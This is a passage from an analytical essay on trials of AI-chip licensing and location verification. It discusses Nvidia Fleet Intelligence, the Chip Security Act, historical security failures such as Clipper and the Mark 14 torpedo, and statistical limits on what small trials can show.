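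The NSA replied, correctly, that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps had simpler options, since they could buy other encryption products. Operators of AI chips may not have an easy substitute, so a comparable flaw would probably matter more. The flaw would also have been awkward to fix, because the session key, the chip's serial number and the check filled all 128 bits of the block. A longer check would have required a new format and new chips.

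Clipper shows that a respectable review can miss a flaw just outside its scope, and people often cite it as an argument for early use. But Blaze needed only a few sample devices and the freedom to publish. His work did not depend on customers making calls, so a red-team test with outside researchers would have provided the same information.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. Its secret exploder was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and go off beneath the keel, where the damage would be greatest. The Navy hid the device even from most of its own submarine crews so that no enemy could prepare a defence, much as armed forces now reserve some radar modes for wartime. Torpedoes were also expensive, and officials didn't like to destroy them. The Navy fired only two live test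 shots with the magnetic exploder, both at an old submarine in 1926, and one failed.

Wartime use revealed three faults, each of which made the next harder to detect. The torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep, partly because the Navy had tested them with practice heads lighter than the real warheads. Crews in Australia demonstrated this in June 1942 by firing torpedoes through a fishing net and measuring the depth of the holes. Correcting the depth made it clearer that the magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all, and in June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to disable it. They then relied on the backup exploder, which was meant to fire on contact. Its firing pin tended to fail when the torpedo hit a ship squarely, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to be duds. Staff at Pearl Harbor found the cause by firing torpedoes at a cliff and dropping them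 from a crane, and submarines had an improved pin by that autumn.

The repairs were simple but took almost two years. For much of that time, the Navy's ordnance officials blamed the crews' aim, just as the banks blamed their customers. Secrecy made this easier because few people outside the design team knew enough about the exploder to challenge the officials.

Each fault had also made the next one harder to find. A trial of AI chip licensing could have the same problem. If a bad certificate stops most renewals in the first week, engineers won't learn how the meter behaves after a month until they fix the certificate and restart the trial.

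The net, cliff and crane used to test the torpedo were all available in peacetime. The torpedo case is therefore a strong argument against letting secrecy prevent realistic tests, but a weaker argument for deploying a device before its designers have run those tests.

### Would a small trial have found these faults?

A limited deployment of AI chips might last six months at a few sites. The table gives a rough judgement of whether a trial on that scale would have caught the main faults in the five cases.

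| Fault | Time to surface | Would a small six-month trial have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test code in cash machines | Three years after a bank printed it | Probably not |
| PIN not tied to the account | 15 years before criminals used it | Probably not, but a good reviewer could have |
| Free credit when voltage dipped | Unknown | Yes, at a site with frequent dips |
| Meters' 2024 date limit | Known from the start | No trial needed |
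| Nvidia driver without the limiter | Weeks | Only if the trial covered later software releases |
| Outside defeat of the revised limiter | Months for part, about a year for all | Only if attackers had a similar reward and told people |
| Clipper's short check | Just over a year after the announcement | Yes, but outsiders with samples would be enough |
| Torpedo depth and exploders | Six months to almost two years of war | Yes, but so would firing at a test target |

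The voltage fault is the only one that clearly justifies a field trial over a cheaper method, and even there the choice of site matters more than the number of meters. Designers were also unlikely to learn about the commuters or the false lightning claims, which also came from the meter programme, through bench tests. Finding most of the other faults required a wider review, more realistic tests or a longer wait.

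### Failures are easier to remember

All five cases are well known because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often first use goes badly. Suppose engineers introduce 100 security devices and 10 fail badly. If people wrote about nine of the 10 failures but only six of the 90 successes, a reader of those accounts would conclude that 60% of such devices fail, when the true figure is 10%.

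In the 18th century, James Watt put sealed counters on the steam engines his customers held to record the engines' revolutions, and his inspectors read the counters to work out what each customer owed. *Monitoring and Metering* mentions this only in passing, but devotes pages to the South African meters' faults.

The cash machine evidence has its own bias, because Anderson drew on plaintiffs, criminals and former bank employees, who had little to say about well-run banks. A senior NSA scientist gave his findings some support from outside banking, telling a workshop in 1993 that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation, although the agency's own records were classified.

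A second bias, in the opposite direction, is that the record omits circumventions nobody detected. The PIN flaw could have remained unrecorded if the criminals had been more discreet. The historical cases are therefore more useful for identifying the kinds of fault that occur than for estimating how often they occur.

Some introductions did go well, including the South African meter programme as a whole. *On the reliability of electronic payment systems* (Anderson and Bezuidenhoudt, 1996) already called it a successful introduction of cryptography, and by December 2019 there were 68 million meters built to the resulting standard in 98 countries. But that standard drew on the failures of the earlier meters, so its success does not show that field experience was unnecessary.

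A trial by Manweb, a British electricity company, was less eventful. In 1993 it decided to test remote meter reading on a large scale. Clay and McEntee (1996) report that the trial met all its original objectives, though the equipment was considerably harder to install and configure than expected. The trial was close to an observation-only deployment, which is a good way to discover such problems.

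Among payment systems, the best example of careful checking before use may be an electronic purse designed for places with poor telephone connections. The cards worked offline, so the designers could not rely on a central computer to catch mistakes. In *The Formal Verification of a Payment System*, Anderson describes using mathematical logic to check the purse's protocol, which he believed was a first for a bank payment system. Visa later developed the purse into its own product. That is a good sign, but a commercial product can still have faults, and a proof about a protocol does not cover the staff who handle the cards.

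Successful deployments can also mislead. The Italian utility ENEL began installing smart meters in 2001, partly so that it could switch non-paying customers to prepayment without sending staff whom gangsters might threaten. Other governments took this as a model. Spain did well with smart meters, but Ontario's programme failed to reduce peak demand, and Anderson also counts Britain's as a failure. He attributes much of the difference to who owned the meters. A contractor could replace a whole street's meters at once if the distribution company owned them. The work was harder to organise when they belonged to competing retailers, which also profited from selling more electricity even though the meters were supposed to save it. Similarly, a smooth licensing trial at a company running its own chips may be weak evidence of how licensing would work for a reseller's customers in another country.

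The clearest success at first use was the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 without having tested the complete weapon. Its designers had tested the parts separately and understood the physics well enough to trust the whole. They were much less sure of their plutonium design, so they first tested it at full scale in New Mexico. Unlike a licensed chip, neither bomb had to withstand years in the hands of an owner who wanted to defeat it.

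## What have attestation and location checks on working GPUs shown so far?

Attestation and location checks have been used on AI chips in the field for only a short time. Nvidia Fleet Intelligence is a free service that monitors GPUs in customers' data centres, checks their identity and firmware, and reports where they are. Nvidia says it covered more than 100,000 GPUs by the end of November 2026. The service is close to a limited deployment of attestation and location verification, although Nvidia first offered it as a maintenance tool. Most public information about it comes from Nvidia.

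### From maintenance tool to export control

In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported, from two unnamed sources, that Google already tracked the location of the AI chips in its own data centres. Unlike Google, Nvidia would be checking chips that belonged to someone else.

Nvidia's software became public in December 2025. The Decoder reported that the software was a response to demands from US officials who wanted to stop smuggling, but that Nvidia described it as a way for operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. The service became generally available in May 2026. In its launch post, Nvidia named the cloud companies Lambda and IREN among the customers whose feedback had shaped the service.

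Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that from November cloud companies in the region had to enrol in the service to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment remained voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November Nvidia announced a much wider requirement, under which "neoclouds" outside the United States (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) would have to use the service to help combat smuggling. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* notes that the announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face three congressional committees.

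Until then, Fleet Intelligence had only observed GPUs, mostly at companies that chose to join. These companies are probably the least likely to smuggle chips, so a year without suspicious results from them would reveal little about smugglers. The new requirement brings in operators who would rather not install the software, and their behaviour should be more informative.

Operators also have a commercial reason to want good results. Richard Rudometkin is head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt the service if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. An honest company in that position has little reason to draw attention to odd results from a check.

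### How the attestation check works

The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server. The agent collects GPU-signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with the reference values that Nvidia generates for each version of the GPU's firmware, and returns a pass or a fail, which the customer sees on a dashboard. The check runs once a day, or whenever the customer requests it.

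A pass means that a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware produced the evidence, provided that nobody has physically attacked the hardware that signs it. The agent only reads data, so it cannot slow or disable a GPU that fails the check.

Fleet Intelligence attests only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors the older Hopper generation but does not attest it, although Hopper's H100 GPUs are capable of attestation. A later release extended monitoring to two other older generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace.

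This gap includes GPUs that are known to have been smuggled. C4ADS, a nonprofit whose findings Tom's Hardware summarises, traced $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102 GPUs through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. These belong to the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations, so Fleet Intelligence could not have attested any of them. None were Blackwell chips, partly because Nvidia did not sell those for most of that period. As newer chips replace older ones, attestation will cover more of what smugglers want. Nvidia's figure of 100,000 does not separate the generations, so the number of GPUs that can attest may be much lower.

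The deployment does not test metering or licensing. The agent collects power and utilisation data that a meter might use, but Nvidia describes signatures only for the attestation evidence, and the other data comes from a server the operator controls. GPUs do not need permission from Fleet Intelligence to keep running.

### Where the location comes from

A GPU can be located by having its machine report its own location, inferring the location from the network connection, or timing the machine's replies to a distant server. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes mandatory chip tracking, argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that operators can easily fake the first two. Of these methods, only timing relies on a physical limit, the speed of light.

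Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's software as using both GPU data and network delays, which suggests that timing plays some part. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Nvidia's launch post does not explain how the service determines a location or how precise the result is. It describes dividing a customer's machines into "compute zones". Customers originally created these zones by hand, but the agent has managed them since version 1.4.1. That may have removed one chance for an operator to enter a false answer, depending on where the agent gets its information.

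The GPU's signature covers its firmware measurements. Unless the same signature also covers the timing exchange, a report could combine a genuine GPU's identity with an unrelated location. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report signed by Nvidia. Nvidia's signature would help an auditor confirm that the customer had not edited the report, but not that the location was correct when Nvidia signed it.

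In CNAS's example, a smuggler moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China. If all of them could attest and the smuggler had enrolled them, they would have passed every check in Malaysia. Nobody in China would have had a reason to reconnect them after the smuggler unplugged them, so even an accurate service would have seen only that they stopped reporting, with no failed check and no signal from a Chinese address.

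Fleet Intelligence records when each machine last reported, and version 1.8 added a chart of the percentage online over the past ten days. But machines also stop reporting because of repairs and network faults. Someone outside the company would have to notice the missing chips and ask to see them. That work would probably fall to Nvidia or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

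Some features that suit a maintenance tool are awkward for export enforcement. Since version 1.7, Nvidia's tool has let customers automatically remove machines from the list after a chosen period offline. This would help a fleet manager keep the list tidy, but an export official would most want to see those machines. The feature is off by default and leaves an audit trail of removals, so an official could still identify the machines if the customer handed over the trail.

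### What the release notes record

The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* cover versions 1.1 to 1.9. Many of the entries are trivial, such as a chart with too many decimal places. A few describe faults that would be more serious if a government relied on the results:

| Version | Fault that Nvidia fixed | Possible effect on an export check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | A hung driver stopped the agent from sending data | A lawful machine goes silent |
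| 1.3 | GB200 GPUs appeared with duplicate serial numbers | An honest inventory looks false |
| 1.4 | One undetected GPU stopped the agent from sending the first inventory for its whole server | Several chips are missing because of one fault |
| 1.6 | Queries to Nvidia's GPU management software timed out | Data is missing for reasons unrelated to the chip's location |
| 1.7 | Users could delete machines from a blank table without seeing which ones | Chips leave the inventory by accident |
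| 1.9 | The agent could fail to enrol on servers managed with Kubernetes, a common cluster tool | A company that tried to comply appears not to have |

Version 1.7 also added a separate error for when attestation cannot run because a protocol it needs is unavailable. This helps distinguish GPUs that the service could not check, which need a technician, from those it checked and rejected, which might need to be investigated.

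The notes don't record how Nvidia found these faults. Customers may have reported some, but Nvidia could have found others in testing or in its own cloud, where it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The list therefore can't show that field use was necessary to find them. Most look like faults a laboratory could reproduce by hanging a driver or hiding one GPU from the software. The duplicate serial numbers might have been visible on a single rack of GB200s.

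None of the listed fixes concerns a GPU that wrongly passed or failed attestation, or that appeared in the wrong country. Such errors may be rare, or Nvidia may deal with them elsewhere, for example by correcting the reference values on its own servers. It used a separate advisory to tell customers that repaired H100s could fail attestation, so one product's release notes probably don't cover all such errors.

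### Missing results

Nvidia's launch post and release notes contain no error rates, no measure of location accuracy and no independent test. Nvidia must have much better evidence than this. If only half of the 100,000 GPUs could attest, daily checks would produce about 1.5 million results a month, which Nvidia could use to work out how often GPUs fail the checks, how many failures have an innocent cause, and how long customers take to fix them.

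News coverage of the 30 November requirement did not supply the missing information. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how audits would verify locations. It adds that the number of GPUs covered does not measure how well the service prevents diversion. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. A neocloud whose GPUs fail the checks for three days in a row therefore can't tell from the announcement whether Nvidia would call it or cut off its supply.

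The number of GPUs that ought to be enrolled is also missing. The service can count only machines that have the agent installed, and a smuggler would leave it off any chip that nobody expected to see. One example of the problem is Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation for suspected smuggling to China. Huang said that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's GPUs. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a later Bloomberg report that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a gap in disclosures does not show where any chip went. If the figure is right, the gap is half the size of Fleet Intelligence's coverage. Attestation would help close such a gap only if someone compared the enrolled chips with a complete list of those sold.

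### The dispute over readiness

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make checks of this kind a legal requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text is fairly clear. The Commerce Department would have a year after the bill became law to require that exported advanced chips be covered by a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them. The original bill allowed 180 days. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site inspections.

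The bill also provides for a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. This would cover the unresponsive chips in the Malaysian example, but also a lawful server with a hung driver that nobody fixed in time.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the Chip Security Act. It objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips in a statement reprinted in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress in a joint letter to evaluate the technology with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before requiring it.

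Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. But former congressional staff said Nvidia had told them in 2025 that location checks would take entirely new technology and be easy to fool, according to a Semafor report that Freedom Bunker also relays.

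People may disagree partly because they mean different things by "feasible". The bill accepts inspections, which Nvidia already carries out, so Foster's account may mean only that Nvidia could comply somehow. The industry association was objecting to mechanisms on the chip, whereas the Fleet Intelligence agent runs on the server and relies on the GPU for signed measurements. The claim that software location checks are infeasible is now hard to defend, since Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify locations. It is easier to defend calling them untested, because installing the agent on 100,000 GPUs shows that Nvidia can distribute the software, but not how the checks perform when an operator lies.

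The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the trade associations want proof at global scale before any deployment. It calls this a catch-22, because nobody can produce that proof without deploying the technology. That is a fair objection to requiring global validation, but it doesn't apply to the request to involve NIST. An evaluation could begin with a few hundred GPUs at known addresses, including some whose operators are allowed to cheat.

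The same group says that working prototypes of location verification already exist on H100s. If so, timing checks would not have to wait for customers to replace their Hopper chips, although someone would still have to supply the attestation that Fleet Intelligence lacks for that generation. A working prototype shows that the software runs, but not how accurate it is. Judging accuracy would require knowing how many chips were tested, how far they were from the landmarks, how often a lawful chip seemed too far away, and whether anyone tried to deceive the test.

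Cost may influence which mechanism Commerce chooses. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that the cheapest option was a "ping", a signal that reveals the chip's location when it connects. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the federal government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money. If Commerce chose inspections instead of pings, the law would produce little new evidence about location checks.

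### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, unanimously according to Foster. Supporters of the bill then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Pressure grew in November after Huang acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the allegation unfounded.

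Reports differ on how far the bill has got. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* says the Senate's version of the defence bill already includes it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, a Reuters story, describes its inclusion as only possible. Both appeared in November, when the White House had not endorsed the measure.

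Congress was still considering it on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass. He did not give separate odds for this measure.

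If the bill became law in December 2026 with the March deadlines unchanged, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement. On Rehman's reading, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about 2030. A year would be enough time for Nvidia to publish failure rates from the GPUs it already monitors, and for outsiders to test the location checks.

Even then, the law would only help officials find out where chips are, not disable them. Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Experience with Fleet Intelligence offers little guidance on that proposal, because its agent has never been able to stop a GPU from running. No operator has therefore lost training time to a mistaken refusal or asked for an exemption to avoid one.

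## How much can a trial of a given size tell?

Suppose a government ran a licensing trial in which 10,000 renewals produced no wrongful refusals. The observed failure rate would be zero, but the true rate might be higher, and the difference could later affect many more chips.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a renewal ends in a wrongful refusal. If renewals are independent of each other, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean run would be very unlikely if *p* were large, so it counts as evidence against large values. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value solves

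(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication, for samples of more than 30. *Detecting a single event* (Bland, 2013) uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and raises the bound to about 3.7/*n*.

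For 10,000 clean renewals, the bound is 0.03%. At that rate, a million chips renewing monthly would still have 300 wrongful refusals a month, and a training job on 10,000 chips would have three. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that. A single failure does not ruin a trial, since one wrongful refusal among the 10,000 would have raised the bound only to about 0.047%.

A large job needs a much lower rate of wrongful refusals, because one refused chip can stall all the others. With monthly renewals, a three-month job on 16,384 chips requires about 49,000 renewals. For a 99% chance that none is wrongfully refused, *p* must be no more than about one in five million. Demonstrating this would take nearly 15 million renewals with no wrongful refusal, or 12 years of monthly renewals on 100,000 chips.

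A test bench that performed ten renewals a second would complete that many in 17 days. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers who were otherwise pessimistic about such testing, accept in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that it can work for systems that run rarely but can be tested quickly. But the bench would only repeat conditions its engineers had thought of. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that as simulated testing gets cheaper, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment is trustworthy.

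### Ten thousand chips may count as twelve

Chips in the same cluster run the same firmware, sit behind the same firewall and renew through the same signing server. A fault in any of these could block renewal for hundreds of chips at once. Ten thousand chips in one building may therefore be closer to one trial than to 10,000 independent ones.

Suppose the 10,000 chips fall into 12 configurations, each with its own combination of firmware, site and signing server, and that all the chips in a configuration succeed or fail together. The trial then has only 12 independent results. The rule of three gives a bound of 25%, which is a little too high for such a small sample. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), gives 22%, so the trial could miss a fault that refuses lawful chips even if more than a fifth of all configurations had it. The bound also assumes that the 12 are a random sample of the places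 where the feature will eventually run, and sites that volunteer for a trial probably aren't.

The 22% is a worst case. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for a best guess. For someone who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 12 clean configurations, the thirteenth would have a one in 14 chance of failing.

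A trial of 10,000 chips in 12 configurations is usually equivalent to somewhere between 12 and 10,000 independent results. A standard approximation from survey sampling estimates this effective sample by dividing the number of chips by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of chips in each configuration and *ρ* measures how strongly their failures are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 833 chips in each configuration, a *ρ* of just 0.01 reduces the effective sample from 10,000 to about 1,070, and a *ρ* of 0.1 reduces it to about 120. These figures are rough because failures are so rare, and a trial without failures provides no data for estimating *ρ*.

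More chips of the same kind would therefore add little information, while more sites could add a lot. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system's reliability differed greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to predict one site's experience from another's. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball report something similar from their own work. A team would test a program until failures became rare, then pass it to a new tester, who often found several important bugs quite quickly.

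Some failures, such as a long outage of the only signing service, would affect the whole scheme at once. Only a longer trial, not more chips, gives more evidence about them. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for a further time *t* without failure. Six months without failure would give an even chance of another six, and a one in three chance of another full year. Reaching 90% confidence in the next year would take nine years without failure, and the trial would still not expose a certificate due to expire in the tenth.

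A second signing service would reduce the risk of an outage, but perhaps by less than its designers expect. If each service is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If they share a bug or an expired certificate, both could be down at once for nearly nine hours a year. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

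### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

In 1984 E. N. Adams published a study of faults in IBM's mainframe software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One customer with one machine would almost certainly never see a given fault of this kind, but a vendor with thousands of customers would keep getting reports of it.

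A trial of 500 chips for six months amounts to 250 chip-years. If a firmware fault causes an error once every 5,000 chip-years on average, the trial has about a 5% chance of exposing it, while a fleet of a million chips would have about 200 such errors a year. If the firmware contained 40 faults like this, the trial would probably expose about two of them, and the fleet would have about 22 errors a day from all 40.

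This calculation assumes that a year on an AI chip exercises the software as thoroughly as a year on a mainframe did, and that different chips exercise it in different ways. Thousands of chips running the same job may all exercise it in the same way. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, also calls Adams's data set tiny, although it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. The data set is better evidence that fault rates vary enormously than it is for any particular rate.

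The same variation explains why testing brings diminishing returns. Common faults show up first, and engineers remove them, which leaves the rarer ones. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Brady and colleagues derive a more general result that in a large program, the average time between failures grows at best in proportion to testing time, so reaching an average of 10,000 hours between failures requires at least 10,000 hours of tests.

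Fixing a fault during the trial may introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired software for a long time. If the firmware changes every month, a six-month trial provides only one month of direct evidence about the final version.

Aviation can require far more reliability than testing can demonstrate. For a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for a single failure. A licence check does not need to be nearly that reliable, because a wrongful refusal wastes money rather than causing a crash. But the target of one failure in five million renewals is still about 500 times stricter than one failure in 10,000 demands, the best reliability that British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s let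 anyone assume for safety-critical software.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and called it absurd to apply the same limit to every system, because some safety systems need only a few lines of code while air traffic control needs a vast network. A small licence check could justify a stronger claim than a large one, particularly if mathematicians can prove parts of it correct.

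Designers can also make each check less critical by having chips renew several days early, so that a failed attempt does no harm as long as a later one succeeds. If each attempt fails 0.03% of the time, two independent attempts would both fail only about once in 11 million renewals, which meets the target. So 10,000 clean renewals and one retry could be enough to protect a large job from random errors. A retry would not help a chip that somebody forgot to register, because both attempts would fail for the same reason.

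### Why most location alarms could be false

In an illustrative case, a country has 100,000 chips, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers, and smugglers have diverted 0.5% of them. A location check detects 90% of the diverted chips and raises a false alarm for 1% of the lawful ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 500 diverted chips | 450 | 50 |
| 99,500 lawful chips | 995 | 98,505 |

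Only 450 of the 1,445 alarms, about 31%, are true. The check wrongly flags only 1% of lawful chips, but there are 199 lawful chips for every diverted one. If smugglers had diverted 0.05% of the chips, only about 4% of alarms would be true. An official who treated every alarm as proof of smuggling would usually accuse an honest operator.

A trial at honest sites could measure the false-alarm rate, but a small one would measure it imprecisely. Ten false alarms among 1,000 independent lawful chips would be consistent with a false-alarm rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the example, the share of alarms that are correct could then be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

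A trial at honest sites can't measure how well a check detects diverted chips, because those sites have none. Testers would have to move some chips on purpose. If they moved 29 and the check caught every one, they could claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of chips moved in that way, though a smuggler might move them differently.

Repeating the check after an alarm could help a lot. If errors were independent from one check to the next, a second check would leave about 10 false alarms and 405 true ones. But if a slow network route caused the first false alarm, it would probably cause the second. Daily checks would be much worse than one check if officials acted on any single failure, because about 26% of lawful chips would fail at least once in 30 days. A trial should therefore report errors for the whole procedure that leads to an accusation, including retries.

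### What trials of different sizes can support

The table below assumes six months of monthly renewals with no wrongful refusals. The configuration counts are again illustrative, and the bounds are at 95% confidence.

| Chips | Configurations | Highest random refusal rate | Highest share of faulty configurations | Chance of meeting a given once-in-5,000-years fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 0.1% | 63% | 5% |
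| 5,000 | 12 | 0.01% | 22% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 60 | 0.0005% | 5% | Over 99.9% |

A trial of a few hundred chips can support the claim that renewal works under ordinary conditions at the sites involved. It should also expose faults that affect one in every few hundred renewals. It can't justify enforcement on a large training job, because a job on 10,000 chips could still have ten wrongful refusals a month.

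With several thousand chips, the worst case for the same job falls to about one random refusal a month. That might be acceptable at the trial sites if chips renew early and can try again. A trial of this size would be a weak basis for requiring the feature elsewhere, since a fifth of new configurations could still have a serious fault.

A trial of 100,000 chips can support strong claims about random errors, and would probably uncover many of the rare faults that smaller trials miss. But it would still last only six months, so it would provide no better evidence about failures of the whole scheme than a trial of 500 chips of the same length.

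If the main worry is differences between sites, 600 chips spread across 60 configurations would give the same 5% bound as the largest trial. They would bound random refusals at about 0.08%, and a test bench could cheaply improve on that. A government would therefore learn more from many small sites than from a few large ones, at least until rare faults became its main concern.

### Why the formulas do not apply to attacks

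All these calculations assume that the trial resembles later use. Littlewood and Strigini say that testing can support a prediction only if the tests are statistically representative of the inputs the system will receive in operation. An attacker looks for inputs that ordinary users would almost never produce.

The Clipper chip, whose check let through one false block in 65,536, shows the difference. If testers had sent it 10,000 random false blocks, it would have had an 86% chance of rejecting them all. After that result, they could have correctly stated that at most 0.03% of false blocks would pass. But Blaze needed only one false block that passed, and he could keep trying until he found one.

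An attacker may need only a week to find a fault that an honest operator would meet once in 5,000 years. He can then use it whenever he likes, and other operators can copy him, so the failure rate can jump from almost zero to almost one without any change in the chip. The trial's clean record would not make this less likely, since attackers may not have tried during the trial or may have succeeded unnoticed.

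Evidence about attacks has to describe the attackers' effort, for example that a team with certain skills spent six months on 20 chips and failed to forge a licence. Uneventful renewals can't substitute for this evidence, however many there are.

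## Would capable attackers show their methods during a trial?

An intelligence service that knows how to forge a chip licence gains little by unlocking a few hundred trial chips, and it risks alerting the maker, who would then fix the flaw. If the service waits, it may be able to unlock far more chips once governments rely on licensing. The trial would then end without an attack, and officials might conclude that the licence is secure.

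### When it pays to wait

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice. An attacker has an exploit (a way to take advantage of a flaw) and decides each year whether to use it. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and persistence, *P*, is the chance if he doesn't. The stakes are what he would gain by using it today. He knows the current stakes, but for later years he knows only how likely different stakes are.

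His best policy is to set a threshold and use the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. Let *q* be the chance that they do so in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of a gain worth 1 next year. The exploit's value, *V*, is then

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*,

which gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes that are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. If stealth is half of persistence, the best threshold rises from 1 to 4 as persistence rises from 10% to 100%, because an exploit that is likely to remain usable is worth saving. Greater stealth lowers the threshold, because the attacker is more likely to be able to use the exploit again. With persistence at 80%, the threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 10% to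 80%. Waiting is also more attractive when very high stakes are possible but rare.

Suppose a foreign service can make chips accept forged licences, and a trial covers 500 chips. Unlocking them for a year is worth 1 unit to the service. Each year there is a 20% chance that the exploit could instead unlock 10,000 chips, worth 20 units. The exploit has a 90% chance of surviving a year if unused and a 30% chance if used. The value of *w* is 0.9.

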